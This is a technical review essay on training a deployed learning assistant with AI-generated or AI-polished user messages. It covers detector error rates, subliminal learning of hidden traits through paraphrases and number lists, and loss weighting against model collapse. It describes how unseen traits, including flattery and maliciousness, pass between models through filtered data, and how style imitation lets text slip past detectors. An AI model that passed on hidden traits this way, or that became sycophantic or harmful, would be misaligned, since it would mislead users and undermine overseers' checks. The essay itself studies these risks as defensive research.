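Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that AI-edited text does not lie on a line between human writing and chatbot writing in measurable features of style. A score from 0 to 1 can lead readers to assume that it does.

The study measured 14 features, such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, in about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated text had a consistent profile. Its lexical diversity (how seldom it repeats words) was two standard deviations above the human average, and its entropy (how evenly it uses words) was one standard deviation above. A simple classifier using only these features distinguished generated from human text with more than 90% accuracy in almost every condition, but with only about 79% accuracy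 for text from GPT-OSS 120B.

Compared with the human originals, edited text had slightly higher lexical diversity and lower entropy, which was not a milder version of the profile of generated text. The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density (the proportion of words that carry content), a feature that had contributed little to recognising generated text. The features separated edited text from generated text well, but separated it from human text much less effectively.

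Editing still leaves traces, which Shan and colleagues found vary with the type of edit, its extent and the model that made it. They also found that neural detectors, which learn their own features from examples, were substantially better than the 14 features at recognising edited text, and that combining the two approaches worked better still. The result rules out simple style statistics as a way to find polished messages, but it is no reason to discard EditLens.

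Estimates of machine involvement warrant caution when the text was edited by a model absent from the detector's training data. EditLens's three-way F1 score fell from 0.904 to 0.850 when Thai and colleagues tested it on text edited or generated by Llama 3.3 70B, which it had not been trained on. Shan and colleagues tested only English text and three editing models, which they asked to change 30%, 50% or 70% of the text. Their findings may therefore not hold for the lightest polishing, which is presumably harder to detect.

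### Why chat messages are harder than essays

Most of the evidence above comes from finished prose of at least a few paragraphs, but messages to an assistant are often much shorter. A detector adds up many weak clues. If the clues are roughly independent, their total grows in proportion to the number of words, while the random variation grows with the square root of that number. The evidence in 45 words is then only about a third as clear as in 400. According to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), published by the same writing-tool company as Utomo's guide, Pangram 4 doesn't score anything under 50 words. If the user sent her 45 words as a separate message, they would get no score. The average user message in the public log LMSYS-Chat-1M is about that long, so a large share of them are probably too short to score.

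Kharisma also quotes Pangram's list of texts that are outside its detector's main scope or more prone to error. The list includes short conversational replies, source code, instructions and templated writing, which together make up a good part of any chat log. Code is difficult for style-based detectors because the rules of a programming language leave the writer fewer choices. Mathematics causes similar trouble. *SnapJudge* tested Pangram 4 and found that its labels caught only 32.4% of AI-written proofs when the text came from a PDF. Students asking for help with a proof may well copy it from a PDF.

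Chatbot answers from ordinary use seem only slightly harder to recognise than AI-written academic prose. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's documentation for the previous version, reports that the detector missed 1.50% of a random sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and 0.00% of AI-written academic texts. A complete answer that a user pastes unchanged is probably the easiest case to detect in the interaction stream, provided it is long enough.

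Language makes a larger difference. Pangram's own figures, as Kharisma reports them, show that it misses 0.34% of AI text in English, 1.78% in French and 5.32% in Urdu. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors independently and found that Pangram 4 missed 29.2% of AI text in languages other than English, while an open version of EditLens missed 63.7%. The two Pangram results come from different test texts, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer with users in many countries should plan for the worse one. Otherwise the learner will treat far more machine text as human in some languages than in others.

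People also paste text from the newest assistants, which detectors may not have learned to recognise. *Hitting a Moving Target* tested Pangram 3.2 on versions of 100 human abstracts that GPT-5.4 wrote shortly after its release. Pangram labelled 66% of them fully human. A later version of Pangram was significantly more accurate, presumably because it had been retrained. Until a detector is retrained, an error rate that was accurate one month can be badly wrong the next, and a deployed learner keeps training in the meantime.

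Detection is also harder when users ask a model to write in their own style. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models samples of 99 authors' work to imitate and ran the output through detectors available in June 2026. Pangram failed to label 10.1% of the passages as AI, or 6.1% if a "mixed" verdict counts as a detection. GPTZero's figures were 10.8% and 8.8%. Few assistant users are trying to fool a detector, but someone who wants an email to sound like her might give a model the same kind of samples.

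### The probability that a flag is right

An error rate doesn't tell a developer how many flags are wrong. That also depends on how common machine-written messages are. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of messages are mostly machine-written, the detector catches a fraction $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest. The probability that a flagged message is mostly machine-written is

$$P(\text{machine} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

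Visokay and colleagues independently estimated $f$, the rate at which detectors flag human text, by running detectors on 20,100 control web pages. Pangram 4 flagged 2 pages (about 0.01%), and the open version of EditLens flagged 1,593 (7.9%). The open version is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, much smaller than the 24-billion-parameter model that achieved the 90.2% accuracy, so its high rate may not apply to the larger model.

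Take 100,000 messages, of which 5% are mostly machine-written, and assume that either detector catches 90% of those. The 5% and the 90% are assumptions, since nobody has published either figure for chat messages. Both detectors then correctly flag 4,500 messages. The open version also flags about 7,500 of the other 95,000, so only 37% of its flags are right. Pangram 4 wrongly flags about 9, and 99.8% of its flags are right. The table shows how the probability changes with the share of machine-written messages:

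| Share of messages mostly machine-written | Flag is right, open EditLens | Flag is right, Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 74% | 99.96% |

The last column assumes that the false-positive rate on web pages also holds for chat messages. If Pangram 4 wrongly flagged 1% of chat messages instead of 0.01%, the probability in the 5% case would drop to 83%. The true rate for chat messages is difficult to measure. For web pages, researchers can estimate it using pages from before 2022, when hardly any could contain AI text, but modern assistants did not exist then, so there are no messages to them from that period. Old forum questions and customer-service chats are possible substitutes, though people may write differently when they know that a machine will answer.

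The calculation also leaves out polished messages, which can matter more than false positives. Suppose that of the 100,000 messages, 5,000 are mostly machine-written, 15,000 are human text that a model polished, and 80,000 are untouched. If the developer flags any sign of AI involvement, and the detector finds it in 80% of the polished messages, that adds 12,000 flags. Even with Pangram 4's false positive rate of 0.01% on untouched text, only 27% of flagged messages are then mostly machine-written. Almost all the flagged messages do contain AI involvement, but most of them are human text that a model polished.

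Counting only the verdict "AI-generated" as a flag mostly avoids wrongly flagging AI-polished messages. Kharisma cites a company figure that Pangram 4 gives this verdict to about 0.01% of AI-polished student writing, which would add only one or two wrong flags for the 15,000 polished messages. The choice of label also affects false alarms on text written without AI. When Pangram introduced labels for AI assistance, it reported that it labeled 0.14% of human essays lightly AI-assisted, over 20 times the 0.0064% it labeled fully AI-generated.

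A detector that is too unreliable to judge single messages can still help to estimate how much machine text the whole stream contains. If a detector flags a fraction $q$ of all messages, the true share is approximately

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the 5% example, the open version of EditLens flags 12.0% of messages, and the formula recovers the 5%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction to estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They let the error rates differ by language, text length and type of site, and included the uncertainty about those rates in the final estimate. A developer would need to do the same for chat messages, because the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate $f$. If 12.0% of messages were still flagged but $f$ were 10% instead of 7.9%, the estimated share would fall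 from 5% to 2.5%.

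## What partly generated text can pass on to the model

Even with a perfect estimate of machine involvement, a developer wouldn't know how much harm the machine's words could do in training. If the deployed learner trains on the 200 pasted words about buying a flat, it may start to repeat their argument, and over many rounds such repetition can lead to model collapse. Generated text can also pass on traits that nobody can see by reading it. This matters most for polished text, because a developer who has checked that the polishing kept the user's meaning might reasonably conclude that the text is safe to train on.

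### Traits hidden in unrelated text

*Subliminal learning* is the passing of a trait from one model to another through generated data that does not mention the trait. In the standard demonstration, researchers instruct a model (the teacher) to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers, then fine-tune (further train) a second copy of the model (the student) on the lists without showing it the instruction. In the original study by Cloud and colleagues, students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after this training, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

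The owl instruction slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes. Suppose it raises the chance that a number starts with 7 from 10% to 11%. Nobody would notice this in one list, but 10,000 numbers would contain about 100 extra sevens, more than three standard deviations above the expected count. A student that learns to predict the lists has to learn to produce those extra sevens. It could memorise the pattern. But because it is a copy of the teacher, a change that makes it behave as if it had the owl instruction would also produce them, and training sometimes makes that change.

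Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, make this more precise. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's hidden instruction and $p(\cdot \mid x, s)$ the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers to a query $x$ under some instruction $s$. The model's average error in predicting the teacher's answers is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]$$

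where $H$ measures how unpredictable the answers are. The first term doesn't depend on $s$, and the second is zero when $s = s^*$. No instruction therefore predicts the data better than the one that produced it, and under mild conditions no other instruction does equally well. In principle, the number lists identify the owl instruction. The proof concerns averages over unlimited, unfiltered data, so it doesn't guarantee that a real student will pick up the trait.

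Student models often acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher model's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that training a student on numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could raise its preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of their 900 tests, each with 30 candidate traits, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. If all the traits were equally likely to gain most, the figure would be about 97%. Traits therefore do transfer, but imprecisely, so a developer who checks only for the trait they suspect could miss the effect.

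### The paraphrase experiment

Number lists are very different from a polished paragraph. Gisler and colleagues came much closer to that case by keeping the text's content fixed and letting the model choose only the wording.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify. The teacher model, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. One version of the teacher had a system prompt, a standing instruction that users don't see, telling it to love dolphins, think about them constantly and let that love show in its answers. A neutral version had no system prompt.

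Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those above 0.95. They also discarded any paraphrase that contained a word from a list of terms related to the animal, such as "ocean" and "swim" for dolphins. GPT-5-mini rescored samples of the remaining paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

The team fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from one teacher and asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. They repeated this with four other animals. For dolphins and eagles they also ran a hostile version, in which a teacher that loved the animal had to paraphrase insults to it, such as a complaint about the dolphin's bloated appearance. The table shows how many percentage points more often students chose the animal than students of the neutral teacher did:

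| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and indistinguishable from chance for owls. For dolphins and eagles, it was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal.

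Some paraphrases softened the insults. In one, dolphins "competing violently" for mates became dolphins "passionately vying" for them. But Gisler and colleagues found only seven such cases for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted sample, when they read the paraphrases that the second judge had rejected. That is probably too few to explain an 18-point gain. No human checked more broadly whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so both judges could have missed subtler differences.

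The experiment is the closest test so far of training on AI-polished text, but ordinary polishing is more like paraphrasing by its neutral teacher than by its dolphin-loving one. Students trained on neutral paraphrases of the hostile dolphin sentences chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance. Little or no change is expected, because the student started with the same preferences as the neutral teacher.

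The risk comes from polishers that differ from the learner in some trait. A company might deploy the same model under a system prompt that gives it a sales goal, and users might send the learner text that the sales version had polished. The polisher could also be an earlier version of the learner with a flaw that the developer has since trained out. In both cases the polished text could preserve the user's meaning and still carry the trait.

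Real messages would also be less concentrated than the experiment's training data, in which every example came from one teacher with one strong preference and about ten examples derived from each original sentence. Hu and colleagues replaced part of a biased set of number lists with unbiased numbers, and the students' preference generally weakened as the biased share shrank. An interaction stream would dilute most polishers' traits in the same way, unless a large share of users used the same polisher.

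### Small adapters and full updates

The strength of subliminal learning also depends on how the student's weights change. Many developers fine-tune with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small add-on called an adapter:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the change, and $r$, the adapter's rank, is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. A low rank limits the matrix's change to a few directions. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000.

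In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B named cats as its favourite animal 9.5% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 39.0% with a rank-8 adapter, but 10.7% with rank 2 and 1.4% with rank 128. Full fine-tuning had no effect. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of particular adapter settings.

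In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that this conclusion was partly wrong. Nief and colleagues had trained every adapter with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, but low-rank adapters need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists, the student named cats 87% of the time with an adapter of rank 1 and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 different lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning.

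The number of different examples mattered more than the amount of training. Training high-rank adapters on the same 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect than training them on 25,800 lists twice. Subliminal learning can therefore still happen with full fine-tuning, but it seems to require far more data from a biased source.

This is awkward for a cautious developer, who would probably choose an adapter because it limits how much each update can change the original model. The developer might also add a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values, but Feng and colleagues found that such penalties increased the transfer. With 10,000 lists, a student with a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference for cats without a penalty. With a penalty, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a student with a rank-8 adapter. They suggest that a simple preference requires only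 a simple change to the student, and that restricted training favours simple changes over memorising the lists. This is still a hypothesis, and more complex traits may need higher ranks.

A learner like SLIFT, which trains two small add-ons to a frozen model, therefore seems more exposed than one that updates all its weights. Ten thousand texts from one biased source might be enough to affect it. Even the 500,000 examples that affected full fine-tuning are few for a popular assistant, since ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. But the texts would have to come from closely related models that shared a trait. Prose may also carry traits differently from numbers. When teachers answered ordinary instructions in prose, Feng and colleagues again found stronger transfer with adapters than with full fine-tuning, but the adapters' rank mattered less.

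Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. A student trained to prefer wolves under Qwen's default prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt, but only 12.9% of the time without it. Another student, trained under a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, reached 97.9% under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same prompt used in training, so their correction doesn't affect this result.

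Nief and colleagues take the effect's dependence on matching prompts as more evidence that it is fragile, but this dependence may offer little protection in practice. A company can easily train a learner under the same system prompt it uses in public deployment, or a slightly older version. The trait would then appear in public use but could be absent when the developer tests the model under another prompt.

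It isn't clear whether Gisler and colleagues trained adapters or all the weights in the paraphrase experiment, because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and OpenAI doesn't disclose which of the two it trains.

### The learner's own text and text from other models

The sharpest difference between two pasted answers may be whether they come from the learner's own family of models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. Some of the Pythia models differed only in their starting weights or in the order of their original training data. Students trained on number lists from teachers with an animal preference, while control students trained on lists without one. The team counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did:

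| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually much weaker. For Pythia, the strongest cases often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

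Larger models follow the same pattern. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student's rate of naming cats fell from 2.0% to 1.2% after training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher. An OLMo student's rate rose from 1.5% to 1.7% after training on numbers from a Qwen teacher. The results for dogs and tigers were similar, and the researchers concluded that no transfer had occurred.

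*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the comparison to ordinary prose and to a skill instead of a preference. A version of Qwen3.6-35B that could count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to everyday instructions unrelated to counting. A student from the same model got better at counting letters by training on those answers, though it stayed far below its teacher. Its control remained at 26.6%. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the same answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

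Prose can also pass a preference from one model family to another by hinting at it. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a model that favours the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions and researchers then filter out every reference to the country. Preferences in such answers can pass to unrelated models, but later work found that people and AI judges can often spot the remaining hints. This kind of transfer is closer to ordinary influence than to a hidden statistical pattern, and a more careful filter might catch the hints.

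Text from another assistant is a risk mainly because of what it says, but text from the same family as the model being trained can also carry traits that no reader would notice. This makes the model's own text less safe than another assistant's, even though it adds little that the model doesn't already produce. The model's own text is also the easiest for a provider to identify, because the provider can search its logs.

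However, the developer can't tell which kind of text it has from the assistant's name alone. A rival product may be built on the same base model as the learner, especially if that model is open. An older version of the learner may be closely related to it, or more distantly related if the developer has since trained a new model from scratch. For the flat message, the developer would want to know which model produced the 200 words about buying, not just that they came from another assistant.

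Rewording generated text doesn't reliably stop it from passing on a trait. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), student models still acquired the trait from paraphrased versions of biased data in many configurations. Users who change a few words of an answer before pasting it back would presumably prevent even less of the transfer. The paper also proposes a modified training method that reduced the transfer and preserved much of what the student was supposed to learn.

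Learning from follow-up messages raises a related problem, even without training on machine-written text. In the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the user's next message has the same role as the teacher's hidden instruction in subliminal learning. If that message is a critique from another assistant, some of that assistant's preferences might influence words the critique never mentioned. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated follow-ups barely changed the probabilities, but subliminal learning works through very small changes. Feng and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their findings apply to self-distillation.

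### The slower route through people

A model can also influence its successors by changing what people write in their own words. Suppose a user is convinced by an assistant's argument for buying a home. A month later she types to the deployed learner, "I know I should be building equity, but I can't face the paperwork." She wrote the whole message herself, and the interface correctly records it as typed. A developer who gives full weight to typed text will still train the learner on the earlier assistant's framing.

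If this happens often enough, it can cause *lock-in*, in which a belief or habit becomes entrenched because the model passes it to users and their messages pass it back to the model. Lock-in is related to path dependence in economics, where a small early choice becomes hard to reverse, as with the QWERTY keyboard. In a deployed learner, a framing slightly more common in one version's replies could become more common in people's messages, and then even more common in the next version's replies.

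Some evidence suggests that users' habits can persist in this way. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed only the opening messages of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 people in the public WildChat logs. They separated the wording of a request, such as "please help me write", from its subject and any material supplied with it. People settled on a small set of phrasings within a handful of conversations and kept using them for very different tasks. Phrasings from a user's earliest conversations came back 5 to 50 times more often in later ones.

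The habits weren't completely fixed, since users began trying new phrasings again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. People whose early messages were more varied also kept using the service longer. The study is observational, so it can't show that early habits cause later ones. It also measures how people phrase requests, which may become fixed much more easily than their beliefs about housing.

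A hundred messages from one long-term user therefore give a model trained on them far fewer than a hundred independent observations of how people write. If the user took their early phrasing from a prompt that another model suggested, that model's style could persist in messages the user typed by hand.

Models can also change the positions people take in writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, for example, reports a shift towards neutral essays. But an essay written with a model's help doesn't show what its author would say a month later without the model. Neither this paper nor the work of Zhu and colleagues follows the full loop from a model's reply to a changed user to a later model's training.

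People learn true and useful things from assistants, as they do from books, so it would also be a mistake to treat every belief that someone got from a model as contamination. If someone learns from a chatbot that a doctor should check a changing mole and later says so, the belief is sincere and the advice is good. A learner that discounted such messages would lose sincere opinions along with borrowed ones. The developer should instead give less weight to the number of people who agree, as with the copied paragraph about housing.

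### What users add to machine text

The main reason to keep partly generated text, despite these risks, is that the user often selected it, corrected it or supplied the facts in it.

Selection alone can teach a model a great deal. Hu and colleagues used a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from existing pairs of answers to a query $x$, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). A model scores each pair by how far a hidden instruction $s$ would increase its own preference for $y^+$:

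$$w = \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log p(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

If $y^+$ leads by 0.2 without the instruction and by 1.5 with it, the score is 1.3. Using an instruction to flatter and agree with users, the team selected 25,000 high-scoring pairs out of 740,000. The selecting model hadn't written any of the answers. All five models trained on these pairs, including four unrelated to the selecting model, became more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Training on pairs selected with an instruction to be malicious made all five more harmful.

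If selection can pass on a trait that isn't apparent in the selected texts, users' choices among machine-written passages should also teach a learner about their preferences. People choose less consistently than a model that computes exact probabilities, so each choice will be a weaker signal. Choosing one draft out of ten conveys at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits, but that information is about the user, and a developer who discards the draft because a model wrote it loses that information. If people tend to keep drafts that flatter them, the learner may also become more flattering without anyone asking for it.

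Corrections are easier to interpret. Suppose a user asks a model for the opening hours of six local clinics, corrects two entries and pastes the list into the deployed learner. Nearly all the text is machine-written, but the two corrections may be facts that no model had. They also make the other four entries slightly more credible, since the user evidently read the list and left those alone. The increase is small because the user may have known the hours of only the two clinics they corrected.

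The 120 polished words in the flat message contain facts that only the user could supply. If the learner discarded the paragraph, it would have only her 45 typed words and the rival's argument, and would have to assess whether buying made sense for her without information about what she could afford.

The learner may benefit from the polished paragraph without imitating it. With a loss mask, it could use the user's facts as context and train only on producing a good reply. The subliminal learning experiments trained students to produce the teacher's text or match its probabilities, so they don't show whether a hidden trait can pass through text that the student only reads.

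## Setting training weights for partly generated text

A loss mask suits text that the model needs only as context. A developer who wants the model to learn from users' own words, for example to simulate users, also has to decide how much weight to give each word.

Training works by reducing a number called the *loss*. For a language model, this is normally the average surprisal of the training text, so reducing it makes that text more probable. A weighted loss gives each token its own training weight:

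$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{-\sum_i \sum_j \omega_{ij} \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j})}{\sum_i \sum_j \omega_{ij}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x_{ij}$ is token $j$ of message $i$, and $\omega_{ij}$ is that token's training weight. A weight of 0 masks the token from the loss.

In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) define a similar loss with one weight per example. They point out that many proposed remedies for model collapse amount to a particular choice of these weights.

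### The trade-off in a simple case

The following illustrative calculation leaves out almost everything about a real language model. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average strength of users' preference for buying a home over renting. The stream contains $n_h$ typed messages and $n_m$ mixed ones. In both groups, individual opinions vary around the true average with variance $v$, but machine text has also shifted every opinion in the mixed messages by the same amount $d$. Averaging over many messages reduces the random variation but not the shift.

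The average of the typed messages has an expected squared error of $a = v/n_h$. For the mixed messages it is $b = v/n_m + d^2$. If the developer gives the mixed average a total weight of $\lambda$ and the typed average the rest, the combined error is

$$E(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)^2 a + \lambda^2 b$$

There is no cross term because the typed average is correct on average and its random error is independent of the mixed messages. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the error at that weight:

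$$\lambda^* = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad E(\lambda^*) = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

With $v = 1$, 100 typed messages and 900 mixed ones, the results depend heavily on the shift:

| | Shift of 0.05 | Shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best total weight on mixed text | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Error at the best weight | 0.0027 | 0.0090 |
| Error if the developer excludes mixed text | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Error if all 1,000 messages count equally | 0.0030 | 0.074 |

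Excluding the mixed messages nearly quadruples the error when the shift is small, and careful weighting is only slightly better than counting all messages equally. When the shift is large, counting all messages equally gives over seven times the error of excluding the mixed ones, and even the best weight is barely better than exclusion.

The best weight also equals the fraction of the error that mixed text can remove. At a shift of 0.05, the best weight is 0.73, so using it cuts the error by 73%. Including mixed text reduces the error until its weight reaches twice the best one, beyond which it increases the error.

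The developer won't know the shift exactly, and underestimating it can do much more harm than overestimating it. Using a weight of 0.73 when the shift is really 0.3 gives an error of 0.050, five times that of exclusion. Using 0.10 when the shift is really 0.05 gives an error of 0.0082, which loses most of the possible gain but is still better than exclusion. A developer who is unsure should therefore assume a larger shift.

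The same result can be written as a weight for each mixed message, relative to 1 for a typed message:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + n_m d^2 / v}$$

This gives a weight of 0.31 for the small shift and 0.012 for the large one. The weight falls as mixed messages accumulate, because each new one repeats the same shift, so a weight that worked for the first thousand messages can be far too high for a million.

The best total weight also depends on how much typed text a group of users provides. Suppose people who write mainly through machine translation send 5 typed messages and 95 mixed ones, with a shift of 0.3. The best total weight on the mixed messages is then 0.67, and the error is 0.067, compared with 0.20 if the mixed messages are excluded. With 100 typed messages, the same shift made mixed text almost useless. Developers should therefore set weights separately for different groups and topics.

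### When mixed text echoes the learner

The calculation so far covers one round of training. A deployed learner also influences later messages, because users paste its answers back or have it polish their drafts.

Suppose a share $s$ of the mixed text's content comes from the learner. Let $e_k$ be the learner's error after round $k$, and suppose its output adds a further tilt $t$ each time, perhaps because it makes every argument for buying sound slightly stronger. The mixed text is then off by $s(e_k + t)$. If the mixed text has a total weight of $w$ and the typed text is accurate, the next round's error is

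$$e_{k+1} = ws(e_k + t)$$

which settles at

$$e = \frac{ws\,t}{1 - ws}$$

With $w = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, the error is $0.72t$ after one round and $1.24t$ after two, and it settles at $2.57t$. Lowering $w$ to 0.5 reduces the final error to $0.67t$. This is also only an illustration, since real users don't repeat a fixed share of what they read.

Combining the two calculations shows that the best weight for a single round can be a poor choice over many rounds. Let $t$ be 0.0625, so the shift in the first round is 0.05, and suppose each round brings 100 new typed messages and 900 new mixed ones. The best weight for one round was 0.73. If the developer keeps using it, and the mixed messages also echo the learner's random errors, the squared error settles at 0.0099, almost the same as the 0.0100 from excluding the mixed messages. The best constant weight over many rounds is about 0.45, which gives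 an error of 0.0050.

Research on models trained repeatedly on their own output supports the concern about repeated tilts. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) covers image generators retrained each round on their own output plus a fixed share of fresh data. One of the four sources of error is enough by itself to move the generator progressively away from the real data. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) studied models trained only on the previous model's output. They found that to avoid collapse, the amount of data must grow faster than linearly over the rounds, and faster still if the estimation method is biased.

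Part of the tilt comes from how words are sampled from a model. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained small models on their own continuations for nine rounds and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 14.8 with sampling from all word probabilities, but to 21.8 when the least likely words were excluded. GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern. Its perplexity rose from 29.3 to 58.6 with full sampling, and to 49.0 without the unlikely words. A developer therefore can't assume that one sampling setting is safer for every model.

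### The theory for and against mixing

The most optimistic results come from He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*. In their setting, a developer collects $n$ new real examples each round, generates $m$ synthetic ones from the previous model, and then discards the old data. This resembles a company that has to delete old chats for privacy reasons. With $k = n/m$, the best constant weight on the real data is

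$$w_{\text{real}} = \frac{\sqrt{k^2 + 4k} - k}{2}$$

With equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, this is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With 100 real examples, 900 synthetic ones and $v = 1$, it is 0.28. The squared error then settles at 0.0028, compared with 0.0053 for weighting all examples equally and 0.0100 for using only the new real data. Synthetic data helps here because the previous model retains some information from real examples that the developer no longer has.

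He and colleagues proved that counting real and synthetic data equally is never optimal in this setting, and that it becomes far less efficient as synthetic data outnumbers real data. Their formula for the best weight also holds for a broad class of regression models when samples are large. In their simulations with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight was about 0.62.

The result depends on the synthetic data adding random error but no tilt. This is the case $s = 1$ and $t = 0$ of the echo calculation above, with random error included. If the model's output also tilted by 0.033 each round, which is one-thirtieth of the standard deviation between individual users, a weight of 0.28 on the real data would be no better than excluding the synthetic data. A developer might easily miss a tilt that small.

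If the developer can keep the old real data, the error can stay within a limit even without careful weighting. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear regression, and Dey and Donoho extended the result to many other statistical models. Suppose every generation adds $n$ synthetic examples to all the data so far, and all examples count equally. The newest examples make up only $1/G$ of the data in generation $G$, so their random error moves the estimate by only $1/G$ of its size. The total squared error is then at most

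$$\frac{v}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \cdot \frac{v}{n}$$

or about 1.645 times the error from real data alone. If the developer discards the earlier data instead, each generation adds a full $v/n$, and the error grows without limit.

This bound limits the damage but doesn't guarantee an improvement, and like the result from He and colleagues, it doesn't cover a tilt. If every generation's output tilted by $t$, the shifts would add up to $t/2 + t/3 + t/4 + \cdots$. That sum also grows without limit, though slowly, reaching $1.9t$ by generation 10 and $4.2t$ by generation 100. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping all the data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

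On the pessimistic side, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, assume that synthetic data differs from real data by an amount that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. In a simple form of their linear regression, the test error is approximately

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 q}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise, $q$ is the number of input features, $n$ is the total number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data is from the real data. More data reduces only the first term. If 1% of the data is synthetic and $c^2 = 1$, the second term is 0.0001, which hardly matters in a small dataset but eventually sets a floor under the error. Their analysis also covers weighting the two sources separately, and the best weight on synthetic data tends to zero as the dataset grows.

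The simple calculation above gives the same result. With a shift of 0.05, increasing both groups a hundredfold, to 10,000 typed messages and 90,000 mixed ones, lowers the best weight on mixed text from 0.73 to 0.04. The estimate from typed messages alone is now accurate enough that even a small shift matters.

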